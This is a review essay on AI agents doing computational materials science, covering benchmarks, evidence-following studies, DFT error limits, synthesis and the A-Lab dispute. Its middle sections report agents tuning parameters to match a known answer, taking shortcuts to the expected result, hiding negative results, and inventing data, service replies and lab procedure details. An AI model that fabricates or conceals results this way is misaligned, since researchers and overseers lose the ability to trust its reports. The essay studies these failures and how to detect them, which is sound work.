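Missing instructions probably explain more of the gap than anything else. In AutoMat, the same agents did far better when they had code or data than when they had to work from the paper, although the two sets of claims also differ in other ways. Even the reduced prompts in CompMat-Bench define the problem precisely, so removing the method from a single task lowered the score by at most nine points. In *MatToolBench*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) saw a much larger effect when they removed all workflow support from a set of plotting tasks in scientific software. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 17 to 5.2 out of 32 points.

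Workflow length matters too, but the CompMat-Bench workflows are too short to show how much. They have three or four stages, while the full studies have 6 to 18 steps.

The grading methods differ as well, but AutoMat's judge passed nearly as many runs as the experts did. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DFT-Agent Bench*, describe how fixed rules can also fail correct work and pass incomplete work. Their reference structure for cobalt oxide was distorted because the calculation had no +U correction, and an agent that rightly refused to submit that structure scored zero. An energy curve that needs seven calculations can fall within the numerical tolerance when only three have finished. Liu and colleagues therefore added a check that the required calculations had run. It rejected 26 of 1,648 runs, 20 of which had high scores for their answers.

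### From passed steps to a whole study

Suppose an agent passes all three chromium nitride tasks separately. In the second, its exchange constants are all 9 percent too high, which is within the tolerance. In the third, it starts from the researchers' exchange constants instead of its own, and a numerical error makes the gap 9 percent too large, which is also within the tolerance. In a complete workflow, the two errors would multiply, because magnon energies are proportional to the exchange constants. The gap would be 1.09 × 1.09 ≈ 1.19 times the reference, or 7.3 meV, and the agent would fail.

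An agent can also do better on a workflow than its single-task scores imply. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 76.7 percent of the input tasks, 96.6 percent of the output tasks and 97.1 percent of the tasks that included running a calculation. Multiplying these rates gives 72 percent for a workflow with one task of each kind, but the model passed 92 percent of its workflow runs with full guidance. An agent that can run its own input files sees error messages and can correct its mistakes, whereas a single wrong file name fails an input task.

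An agent that passes a workflow has completed only part of a study. Zhang and colleagues divided the chromium nitride study into seven steps, and the workflow includes only some of them. Its prompt also specifies the material and the quantity to calculate. An agent passes if its answer agrees with Zhang and colleagues' own calculation, which sometimes differs from the published value because papers leave out some of the inputs.

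### Choosing questions and recognising wrong claims

Neither AutoMat nor CompMat-Bench tests whether an agent can choose a question worth answering. People selected every claim and task, and Zhang and colleagues excluded studies that propose new ideas or concepts. FrontierPhysics doesn't test this either, since its questions come from projects on which physicists had already spent an average of about nine months.

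The two materials benchmarks also don't test whether an agent can recognise a claim that can't be reproduced. Experts had identified all of AutoMat's claims as reproducible, so an agent that always accepted the paper's claim would never be wrong about it. The agent that adjusted its temperature range until the accuracy matched could have appeared to confirm a false claim in the same way.

The benchmark in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* includes results that nobody can reproduce because data are missing. Missing data are probably easier to notice than a wrong number, so a stricter test for materials science would include some claims with planted errors, such as an adsorption energy from calculations with mismatched settings, and count how often agents confirm those claims.

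## Whether agents follow the evidence

The AutoMat agent that tried several temperature ranges had been given the accuracy it was supposed to find, and it kept the range whose result came closest. In open research nobody supplies the answer, but an agent's training may still lead it to expect a particular answer and report it regardless of the calculations. A correct conclusion doesn't show that the agent followed the evidence, because the expected answer is often right. To check, researchers have gone through agents' records step by step and changed the evidence to see whether the conclusion changes too.

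### Coding 626 traces

Ríos-García and colleagues tested their agents in eight domains. Four have a well-defined procedure: molecular simulation, building surfaces with adsorbed molecules, training models to predict material properties, and operating an atomic force microscope. Planning the synthesis of a molecule takes more strategy. Identifying unknown molecules, dissolved ions and hidden circuits requires the agent to form and test hypotheses.

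The researchers selected 626 traces from more than 25,000 runs. A trace is the written record of an agent's reasoning, actions and results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement and commitment to an answer in the traces. It then linked them, for example a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed, or a hypothesis to its updated version.

In 68 percent of the traces, the agent collected evidence that it never used. In 53 percent, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence in 26 percent of the traces, and it tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in only 7 percent.

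In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester. It simulated the ester's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment had only three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" but then gave the isopropyl ester as its final answer, remarking that simulations can have errors.

The three models behaved quite differently:

| Percentage of traces with | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
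|---|---|---|---|
| evidence never used | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| a revision after contrary evidence | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| a contradiction left unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |
| no revision at all | 57 | 78 | 82 |

Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three, revised its hypotheses most often but also left evidence unused most often. One reason may be that a single unused result is enough for a trace to count. If an agent fails to use 5 percent of its results, the chance that a trace with n results contains at least one unused result is

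P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 40 percent for 10 results and 79 percent for 30. Sonnet 4.5 made the most tool calls, so its traces had more chances to count. Some unused results are also harmless, such as a routine list of files. The figure of 68 percent is therefore not the share of evidence that agents ignore.

The 26 percent is hard to interpret too, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. Comparing revisions with unresolved contradictions is more informative, although one trace can contain both. Sonnet 4.5 has nearly twice as many traces with a revision as with an unresolved contradiction, while GPT-4o has slightly fewer with a revision than with an unresolved contradiction.

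The coding method probably makes the agents look worse than they are. The coding model was told to add a link only when the text explicitly supported it, and to leave it out if in doubt. Evidence with no link counts as unused, so an agent that used a result without saying so would appear to have ignored it. Three experts agreed with 95.7 percent of the labels in a sample of 25 traces, but they were reviewing labels the model had assigned, so their agreement may not reflect links it missed. Some agents may also have lost evidence instead of ignoring it, because the software cut old tool results to 100 characters when the conversation grew too long.

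The traces show that agents sometimes write down a contradiction and carry on anyway. The newest of these models is from September 2025, so we can't tell from the traces how often today's agents do this.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

An agent can also use its evidence, get a result that holds up, and explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for this in a simulation of particles passing a light detector in ice. The agents had to find out whether the arrival times of the light can distinguish muons from electrons. One measure that works is

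f = (photons within 1 nanosecond of the first) / (all photons)

Muons produce a sharp first burst of light, so their f is higher. At 10 metres, f is 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 received only the question, and none of them chose this measure. Three computed a similar one, but used a window covering the first 20 to 25 percent of each event's duration. At 10 metres, that window contained 92 percent of the photons from electrons and 69 percent of those from muons. The agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper burst, but muons do. An electron event has about eight times as many photons as a muon event, so a few late ones stretch its duration and most of the others fall into the first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produce only about four photons, the difference disappears. The agents could have found the mistake by applying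 a fixed window to the data they already had.

Eulig found a wrong explanation behind a result that looked right in 4 of 20 runs with Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models. In five of the Opus runs, the prompt falsely claimed that electrons have the higher f, and all five agents rejected the claim because their data contradicted it. But one of them then justified its choice of a different measure by saying that muon photons naturally spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, apparently without checking this against its own data, which gave 6.7 nanoseconds.

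The study is small and covers one field, and Eulig coded all the runs alone, so it is evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is. In materials research, a wrong explanation would do the most harm when someone uses it to choose the next material. For example, an agent might correctly find that one metal binds carbon monoxide weakly but give the wrong reason, and then search among the wrong alloys.

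### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

If an agent proposes the textbook law of gravity, it may have worked the law out from the data or simply remembered it. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, separated these possibilities by changing the laws. A Claude Code agent received observations from an invented world, with neutral names for the variables, and had to find the governing equation. In one world, gravity follows

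F ∝ 1/rᵖ

with p = 2.3 instead of the familiar 2. Chauhan tested each proposed law in two ways, by using it to predict new motion and by comparing its formula with the true one. In 20 trials with altered laws, eight proposals predicted well and five matched the true law.

Agents often passed one test but not the other. In one world, drag is proportional to speed to the power 1.6, whereas the textbook law makes it proportional to speed. All five agents predicted the motion well, but only one found the correct law. Another agent fitted a power of about 1.54 but reported the textbook law because it was simpler. Its predictions still passed, because drag slows everything down and different laws can soon lead to similar motion.

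With gravity, four of five agents found the right exponent. One of them rejected an exponent of 2 because the orbit's closest point moved from one orbit to the next, which doesn't happen under the inverse-square law. So agents can abandon even a familiar law when the data clearly contradict it. Only one of the five predicted the motion well, probably because small errors in the other constants built up over many orbits.

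The study is unfinished. Chauhan had attempted 23 of 60 planned trials, and only two finished trials used the normal laws. That is too few for a comparison, so nobody can tell whether the agents failed because the laws were unfamiliar or because the problems were hard.

### Newer models and reversed data

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran a more complete test on newer models. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells and made altered copies of the data for each. They removed the evidence for the correct answer from some copies and changed others so that the evidence supported a different option. An ordinary statistical calculation confirmed that every change had the intended effect.

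An answer counted as grounded in the evidence only if the agent was right on the original data, changed its answer or reported a problem when the evidence was missing, and switched to the new answer when the evidence was reversed. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Base model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Grounded in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
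| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, did best at following the evidence, although part of its lead comes from changing its answer without mentioning that evidence was missing. The stronger models could answer most of the questions before opening a file. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions, the share of Claude runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent. So the agents could usually analyse the data correctly, but their prior knowledge seems to have interfered.

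Most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned that the data contradicted well-established facts. A good biologist might also distrust such data, but would point out the conflict. The format made the problem worse because the agents had to choose one of the options. Adding an option for insufficient data more than halved how often Claude Code agents gave the original answer after the evidence was removed, but it didn't help when the evidence was reversed.

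These results give no sign that stronger models follow the evidence better. They also don't establish a trend over time, because the older models were given different tests. An agent could face the same conflict in DFT if it remembers the measured answer and its functional gives a different one. In the platinum study, the DREAMS agents reported PBE's answer rather than the experimental one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because PBE's error on platinum is well known and the agents may have remembered it too.

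### Error, carelessness and concealment

An agent that misreads a manual makes an error that better information can correct. An agent that has a contrary result in its own files and doesn't use it is reasoning carelessly. An agent conceals something when its report omits or misstates what it found or did. A reviewer can detect concealment by comparing the report with the record, without guessing at the agent's intentions.

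*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents followed the evidence in 800 runs. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted 100 research tasks based on published papers, and another agent examined the code, logs, data and reports. In 82.5 percent of runs, the research agent found a serious flaw in its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. One agent noticed that its baseline was broken but didn't make the one-line fix, and it opened its abstract with the resulting claim.

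In 72.1 percent of runs, the code didn't match the agent's description of it, and in 78.1 percent the agent overstated its findings and hid negative results. These rates varied little between models, but the rate of invented results ranged from 3 runs in 100 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 to 36 in 100 for Qwen3.7-Max.

The examining agent agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). Fei and colleagues are less confident about failures that depend on judging what the agent understood, and the 82.5 percent figure is for a failure of this kind. Even if the true figure were much lower, asking an agent to review its own work would not be enough.

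Fei and colleagues suggest that software could address this kind of carelessness by holding back the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. This wouldn't correct errors that the agent never noticed, and it wouldn't reliably stop concealment, since the agent could leave the flaw out of its review. Detecting concealment requires a comparison with logs that the agent can't edit.

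### Reports without data

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested agents on tasks that they could not honestly complete. In one, the data file had column headings but no data. In another, the agent had to use an online service for which it had no access key. Seven models each attempted the benchmark's 33 scenarios once. The researchers judged that 15.6 percent of the runs involved misconduct, and that 34.2 percent involved either misconduct or seriously flawed work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one case of misconduct, GPT-5.2 two, DeepSeek V3.2 three, Gemini 3.1 Pro five, Qwen3.5 six, GLM 5 seven and Kimi 2.5 Pro twelve.

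Sonnet 4.6's one case involved the file with no data. The agent reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave average vibrations and temperatures, and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that weren't in the file. However, no agent broke the more familiar rules against tuning a model on its test data or reporting only the favorable measures.

The prompt had forbidden the agents to stop because of errors or missing data. Yang, Liu and Xu removed this pressure in the three missing-data scenarios and ran each one three times per model. Removing it hardly changed the share of runs with made-up data, which went from 57.1 to 55.6 percent, but the share in which the agent failed to disclose it fell from 20.6 to 3.2 percent. The DREAMS agent that passed off 80 Ry as legitimate had also been told to report a value it didn't have.

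Yang, Liu and Xu write that all seven models made up data when none was available, but their repeated runs don't support this. One of the three scenarios included a week of real measurements, and no agent under pressure made up data there. In the other two, six models made up data every time under pressure, while GPT-5.2, a 2025 model, never did, with or without pressure. The researchers graded the runs themselves and didn't measure how well their grades agreed.

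### Open shortcuts and invented records

Agents sometimes cheat openly. In one task set by Fei and colleagues, an agent had to learn from examples how to solve several equations. The task's documentation gave the exact solution to one of them. The agent submitted that formula without reading the training data and said so in its log.

In another task, an agent had to search for the best way to correct errors in a quantum computer. Its program contained a real search but by default skipped it and returned a stored answer. The agent disclosed this in the code. A grader could have caught it immediately by checking which part of the program had run, but not by looking only at the answer.

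Some agents in SciIntegrity-Bench invented records to support their results. When it had no access key for an online service, Qwen3.5 made up the service's reply, including a message identifier and usage figures, and wrote its report as if the reply were real. Kimi 2.5 Pro had to turn incomplete laboratory notes on making copper nanoparticles into a full procedure. Where the notes were marked as unfinished, it filled in details such as a centrifuge speed of 4,000 revolutions per minute and attributed them to the literature. Yang, Liu and Xu point out that a wrong temperature in such a procedure could cause an accident.

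Neither report would have looked suspicious on its own. A reader could detect the invented reply by checking the logs, which would show that the agent never reached the service. To find the invented steps, the reader would have to compare the procedure with the original notes.

### Whether only training can help

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that developers will probably have to train models to reason scientifically, because scaffolds alone can't fix the problem. But neither scaffold they tested required an agent to account for its evidence.

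Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a scaffold that requires an agent to tie changes in its beliefs to evidence. Their agent, which runs on GPT-5.5, records each hypothesis in a registry with a probability that it is true. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence, and it can declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. They asked the agent which crystal structures a machine-learned potential prefers for various families of compounds, and why. In one run, it assigned a probability of 0.50 to a textbook explanation based on distortions around certain metal atoms, then lowered the probability to 0.14 and rejected the explanation. An agent with the same model and a conventional planning scaffold spent 83 percent of its research steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief.

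Part of this difference is built in, because using the registry's tool automatically counts as updating a belief. The researchers ran each scaffold only three times and compared how the agents worked, not whether their conclusions were right. The agent also judged its own evidence, and every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. *EvoSCM* (2026) offers better evidence on results. Its agents keep an explicit causal model and revise it after experiments, and they gave more accurate explanations and predictions than other agents in three domains. The causal models also worked when the researchers transferred them to different base models.

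Checks by someone other than the agent can also help if they test the right thing. Eulig turned an agent's explanation into a prediction for a distance that the agent hadn't used to support it. This exposed four of the seven wrong explanations, and recomputing the known good measure exposed the other three. But Eulig designed both checks after seeing the cases, and the recomputation works only when someone already knows a good measure. Zhang and Li found that language-model judges with the original answer key nearly always preferred agents that ignored reversed evidence. Once instructed to grade the use of evidence, the judges mostly preferred agents that followed the reversed evidence.

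Measures other than training can therefore help. A scaffold can make an agent record why it changed its conclusion, and software can block a report that contradicts the logs. Neither can supply an explanation that the agent never considered, and Fei and colleagues expect the base model to matter most there. Rates of misconduct and invented results also differ widely between models, which suggests that training has a large influence. Training may sometimes do harm. Yang, Liu and Xu suspect that it rewards models for finishing a task over reporting that it can't be done, though they didn't compare models before and after such training.

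## From a verified calculation to a real material

An agent can follow its evidence, report it honestly and still be wrong about a real material, because the evidence comes from a simulation. The DREAMS agents, for example, calculated that carbon monoxide on platinum is most stable in the hollow site, but in experiments it sits on top of a single platinum atom.

### A preference that comes from the functional

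The agents' result agrees with earlier PBE studies that Wang and colleagues cite, which favour the hollow by 0.10 to 0.24 eV, so the error comes from the functional, not the agents. The usual explanation is that semilocal functionals place an empty orbital of carbon monoxide too low in energy, so electrons flow into it from the metal too easily. This strengthens the bond most in the hollow, where the molecule touches three atoms.

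Wang and colleagues found this flow of electrons when they analysed the agents' structures. In the hollow, the molecule takes 0.15 to 0.18 more electrons from the platinum than it does on top, and its carbon-oxygen bond is longer. They conclude that the stronger electron sharing makes the hollow the more stable site. That explains the calculated result, but real carbon monoxide is more stable on top, so a plausible mechanism is weak evidence that a calculated result is true.

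### Why ten standard deviations were not enough

The agents also estimated how much the answer depends on the functional. They used BEEF-vdW, which comes with a large ensemble of variants whose fitted coefficients differ slightly. Its developers chose the variants so that the spread of the variants' predictions roughly matches the functional's typical errors on its training data.

The ensemble gave an average energy difference of 0.12 eV between the two sites, with a standard deviation of 0.01 eV. A difference of zero, which would make the sites equally stable, is more than ten standard deviations from that average. If the standard deviation covered every source of error, there would be practically no chance that the molecule prefers the top site.

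To see what it leaves out, write the energy difference from variant i as

Δᵢ = Δ_real + b + eᵢ

where Δ is positive if the hollow is more stable, b is the error that all the variants share, and eᵢ is the part that varies between them and averages out to zero. The average over the ensemble is Δ_real + b, while the standard deviation measures only the spread of eᵢ. Since Δ_real is negative in experiments, b must be larger than 0.12 eV, or twelve standard deviations. The variants share this error because they all build the energy from the same ingredients, and changing the coefficients doesn't add the missing physics.

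The ensemble doesn't even cover other common functionals. The agents' LDA result, 0.318 eV, is about twenty standard deviations from the ensemble's average. Wang and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to functionals that use the density and its gradient, and they expect results from such functionals to keep differing from experiment here. Comparing calculations with measurements on similar systems could give a more realistic error estimate.

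### The energy above the convex hull

Most searches for new materials depend on a different energy comparison, which tests whether a compound is stable. A compound can release energy when it forms and still be unstable, because the same atoms might have an even lower energy as a mixture of other compounds. The lowest energies available at each composition form the convex hull. A compound's energy above the hull is

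E_above = E(compound) − E(lowest-energy mixture with the same atoms)

and it is zero for a stable compound.

Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, give energies for barium titanates that show how this works. Barium oxide (BaO) and titanium dioxide (TiO₂) release 262 meV per atom when they combine into BaTiO₃. If the two oxides have an energy of zero, BaTiO₃ is at −262. Another compound, Ba₂TiO₄, contains the same atoms as one unit of BaTiO₃ and one of BaO. BaTiO₃ has five atoms per unit and BaO has two, so the energy of that mixture is

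(5 × (−262) + 2 × 0) / 7 ≈ −187 meV per atom

At −285 meV per atom, Ba₂TiO₄ is 98 meV per atom lower than this mixture, so it is stable against decomposing into it. If its energy had been −170 meV per atom, forming it from the oxides would still release energy, but it would be 17 meV per atom above the hull and would tend to decompose into BaTiO₃ and BaO.

However, a result of 17 meV would not settle the question. According to Pires and colleagues, formation energies from standard functionals are typically wrong by tens of meV per atom, which is about the margin by which most compounds are stable. These errors partly cancel between similar compounds, but an agent can add larger errors, as AutoDFT may have done. A candidate can also appear stable only because nobody has calculated its strongest competitor.

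The hull is a fairly weak guide to what chemists can make. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* that the Materials Project lists 21 forms of silica within 10 meV of the hull, and that cristobalite, a common natural form, is not among them. They also tested a rule that accepts every compound within 50 meV of the hull. It accepted about 80 percent of the compositions that people had already made, but these were only 53 percent of everything it accepted. The 53 percent figure is probably too pessimistic, since chemists may never have tried to make many of the others.

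### Potentials and unfamiliar crystals

Large searches often use machine-learned potentials to estimate the energy above the hull. These potentials can have especially large errors for crystals unlike their training data, and searches for new materials tend to produce such crystals. *Discovery and recovery of crystalline materials with property-conditioned transformers* (2025) gives examples from a model that generates crystals for solar cells. The table compares a potential's energies and the predicted limits on solar-cell efficiency with the DFT values.

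| Candidate | Above hull, potential (meV per atom) | Above hull, DFT (meV per atom) | Predicted efficiency limit | Efficiency limit from DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rb₂(NbBr₃)₃ | 17 | 1 | 29.8% | 13.3% |
| K₂NaSnSb₂ | 0 | 35 | 27.9% | none (metal) |
| K₂Cu₃S₄ | 64 | 183 | 26.4% | none (metal) |
| CsSnTe₂ | 72 | −329 | 28.4% | none (metal) |

A negative value means the candidate has a lower energy than any known mixture. The potential's error for CsSnTe₂ is 401 meV per atom, far more than the margins that usually determine stability. Three of the candidates are also metals in DFT, which makes them useless as solar absorbers.

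A potential that predicts one property well may predict another badly. When Ko and colleagues used Potente to test three potentials on 1,000 crystals, Orb-OMAT had the largest average error for resistance to compression (16.9 GPa) but the smallest for resistance to shear (13.9 GPa). An agent therefore needs a test on the property it is predicting, using materials similar to its candidates.

### Heat, disorder and contact with other materials

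The energies on a convex hull usually describe motionless atoms at absolute zero. At a temperature T, a material instead settles into the state with the lowest free energy,

F = E − TS

where the entropy S is larger when the atoms can arrange themselves in more ways. Pires and colleagues' agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, took this into account when it searched for a new solar absorber. It had picked SrSnS₂, but the best way to make this compound, from SrS and SnS, releases only 6 meV per atom. If the strontium and tin atoms mix randomly over the same sites, the free energy falls by

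½ kT ln 2 ≈ 30 meV per atom

at 1,000 K, where k is Boltzmann's constant and the factor of ½ is there because half of the atoms are metals. Unless mixing itself requires a lot of energy, a furnace will probably produce a disordered alloy instead of the predicted crystal. The agent dropped the candidate for this reason.

The agent then chose Sr₂ZnP₂, for which a machine-learning model predicted a suitable band gap of 1.63 eV. Pires and colleagues later calculated 1.50 eV. The agent found only one report of the compound, from 2011, in which half of the zinc sites were empty. A DFT calculation must give each empty site a fixed position, but in a real crystal the empty sites may be scattered, which could change the gap. Surface calculations have a similar limitation, because a perfect slab has none of the steps and missing atoms where many reactions take place.

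Leaving out entropy can make a working reaction look impossible. Barium carbonate and titanium dioxide are standard industrial ingredients for BaTiO₃, but they don't react in calculations at absolute zero. They react in a furnace because the carbonate releases carbon dioxide, a gas with high entropy.

In use, a material also has to withstand contact with air, electrodes or a container. Pires and colleagues calculated whether each pair of 193,416 stable compounds would release energy by reacting. Of the 18.7 billion pairs, 17.4 billion, or 93 percent, would. Many of these reactions are too slow to matter at room temperature, but a compound on the hull can still react with other materials in a device.

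### Finding a way to make it

Even a stable compound needs a practical recipe. Pires and colleagues searched their reactions for ways to make BaTiO₃ and found 688,006 pairs of ingredients that would put all the barium and titanium into the product. Only 284 leave a by-product that a laboratory can remove, and another six leave none. Four of those six are known recipes, and the agent found that one of the other two rests on a database error.

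The energy a reaction releases is a poor guide to choosing a recipe. When Pires and colleagues ranked recipes this way, the ranking did worse than chance at picking the ingredients chemists had used. The reactions that release the most energy often need reactive metals or peroxides, which chemists avoid handling in air.

Language models can suggest synthesis recipes about as well as chemists can, at least for one family of materials. In *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), chemists and language models wrote recipes for known and unknown compounds related to the mineral perovskite, and the researchers tried the recipes in the laboratory.

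| Recipes | Known compounds, round 1 | Unknown compounds, round 1 | Known compounds, round 2 | Unknown compounds, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 83% | 17% | 79% | 22% |
| Language model | 75% | 22% | 71% | 14% |

Each figure has an uncertainty of 6 to 10 percentage points, so the differences between humans and models could be due to chance. Humans and models both did far worse on unknown compounds. Some of those compounds may not be stable, in which case no recipe would have worked. The joint effort did produce a new compound, Ba₃PtO₅, with a new type of crystal structure.

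### Candidates that reached the laboratory

Computers have identified millions of apparently stable crystal structures, but according to *From prediction to realization*, laboratories had made only several hundred of them. MOFGen, which designs metal-organic frameworks, was one of the first agent teams whose designs reached the laboratory. Jaffrelot Inizan, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *System of Agentic AI for the Discovery of Metal-Organic Frameworks*. A language model proposes formulas for the linkers, the organic molecules that connect the metal atoms. A diffusion model then generates the crystal structures by starting with randomly placed atoms and moving them step by step into a plausible arrangement. Other agents relax the structures, discard unrealistic ones and estimate whether chemists could make the linkers.

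MOFGen generated 259,559 structures. Strict rules written by experts reduced the linkers to 349, and within a few weeks the researchers had made five frameworks. Chemists chose which linkers to try, so five out of 349 isn't a success rate. The software that predicted whether a linker could be made may also have been too optimistic. In a blind survey, chemists agreed with 75 percent of its negative predictions but only 40 percent of its positive ones.

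The five frameworks use only three linkers. The first was already known from an aluminium framework, and the researchers combined it with zinc. The second is a molecule that chemists could buy, which they used in place of a similar generated molecule that is hard to make. The third appears in the other three frameworks. MOFGen had proposed it often, and the researchers describe it as new to frameworks. In one of these three, solvent molecules attached to the zinc and distorted the crystal. In another, made with aluminium, the researchers could not work out how the parts connect, so X-ray measurements support four of the five structures. The suggested uses, such as collecting water from air, still need testing.

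Prein and colleagues started with 4.4 million simulated crystals and ranked them with a model trained on which compounds people had already made. Further filters reduced the list to about 500 and then to 80, partly by having a language model search the web for signs that someone had already made the compound. The researchers tried to make 24. Eight samples stuck to their containers and couldn't be measured. Seven of the other 16 matched the target, which is 44 percent of the measured samples, or 29 percent of all attempts. Most of the successes resembled known compounds, and several were already known but wrongly listed as theoretical. One of the new compounds made up only 3.3 percent of its sample.

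### The dispute over A-Lab

There had already been a public dispute over whether compounds made by A-Lab were really new. A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that mixes and heats powders, identifies the products by X-ray diffraction and adjusts the recipe if an attempt fails. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* and claimed, in Chemistry World's summary, that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

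Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined A-Lab's results one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. Of the 36 products they counted as claimed full successes, 35 had at least one problem. In 18 cases, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray data too poorly to identify the powder. In 24, the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing in the data showed that the atoms were ordered. Three compounds were already in the standard database of known crystals.

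One of the targets was Mg₃NiO₄, in which magnesium and nickel should occupy separate sites. This order would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has none. The atomic spacing is about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's to nickel oxide's, as expected if the two oxides had mixed randomly in a three-to-one ratio. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years.

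Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied with new evidence that the products contained the right elements. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Ceder acknowledged that a human could analyse the X-ray data better and said the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily to science. They also reanalysed the X-ray data by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes; the other four were inconclusive.

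The correction withdraws the claim of scientific novelty, but it doesn't fully resolve what A-Lab made. Szymanski and colleagues count 36 targets as made, whereas Leeman and colleagues think about two thirds of the claimed successes are known disordered compounds. X-ray diffraction sometimes can't show which view is right. Tin and antimony, for example, have almost the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so ordered and disordered versions of a compound containing both can give nearly identical patterns.

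A similar mistake followed with MatterGen, Microsoft's model for generating crystals. In 2025, its developers reported making one of its predictions, a tantalum chromium oxide, in a disordered form. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that the X-ray data fit a compound first reported in 1971, which was already in MatterGen's training data. The material was meant to be exceptionally hard to compress, but its measured stiffness was 169 GPa, compared with 181 GPa for the known compound. Neither A-Lab's original study nor MatterGen used a team of language-model agents, but agents that check novelty against the same databases could make the same mistake, because those databases often describe disordered materials as ordered ones.

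### Putting experiments in the loop

An experiment can reveal errors that more calculations with the same functional would repeat, and it gives agents something new to learn from. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) present SynAgent, whose agents control equipment that deposits thin films. The agents write, test and revise an explanation of how the process works. They try conditions they expect to fail as well as ones they expect to succeed. An agent that tried only promising temperatures might never find where the process stops working.

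In 18 experiments on films of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material, SynAgent found that the films begin to crystallise abruptly above a certain temperature and grow best between 650 and 690 °C. Because this was a single campaign on a well-known material, it shows that agents can run an experimental loop, but not yet that they can discover a new compound this way.

Experiments also take much longer than most simulations. Pires and colleagues note that testing a synthesis often takes weeks. Prein and colleagues were fast, making their 24 attempts in three days. At that rate, trying all 4.4 million of their starting structures would take about 1,500 years, while the shortlist of 500 would take two months. Simulations therefore still have to eliminate nearly all the candidates, and a good material they reject never reaches the laboratory.

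Robots can speed up this stage. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, with an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments. A jammed rack or spilled sample can still stop all work until a graduate student fixes the problem. Most laboratories are less automated. For metal-organic frameworks, *The Rise of Generative AI for Metal-Organic Framework Design and Synthesis* (2025) describes experimental testing as mostly manual and limited to a small share of the generated candidates.

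Synthesis results can also be hard to learn from. A failed synthesis may mean that the compound is unstable, that the recipe was wrong or, as with Prein and colleagues' eight lost samples, that the powder stuck to its container. An agent that always attributes failure to the compound will abandon good candidates. A false success can do more damage. A-Lab adjusts a recipe only when its software classifies the target as missing, so mistaking another X-ray pattern for the target's ends the search for that compound and may lead to poor choices of later experiments.

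## Which decisions people keep

A-Lab's software decides whether a synthesis has worked, and the chemists who disagreed with it could object only after publication. Such decisions are a better measure of a system's autonomy than the amount of work it does. A fixed workflow can run hundreds of thousands of calculations unaided, but the expert who wrote it made every decision in advance, whereas an agent that changes the settings of a failed run makes at least a small decision itself.

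### Six levels and five stages

Wang and colleagues rate automation in computational materials research on six levels, L0 to L5, by analogy with self-driving cars. They divide a study into five stages: the scientific question, the design space (the set of candidates to consider), the search through that space, the calculations, and the handling of exceptions such as failed runs. At each stage, the decision can be made by a person, a machine, or a machine under human supervision.

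Fixed workflows are at L1. Agents that can respond to unexpected errors reach L2 or slightly above. At L3, a system searches on its own within a design space that the scientific objective defines. At L4 and above, it builds or changes the design space itself.

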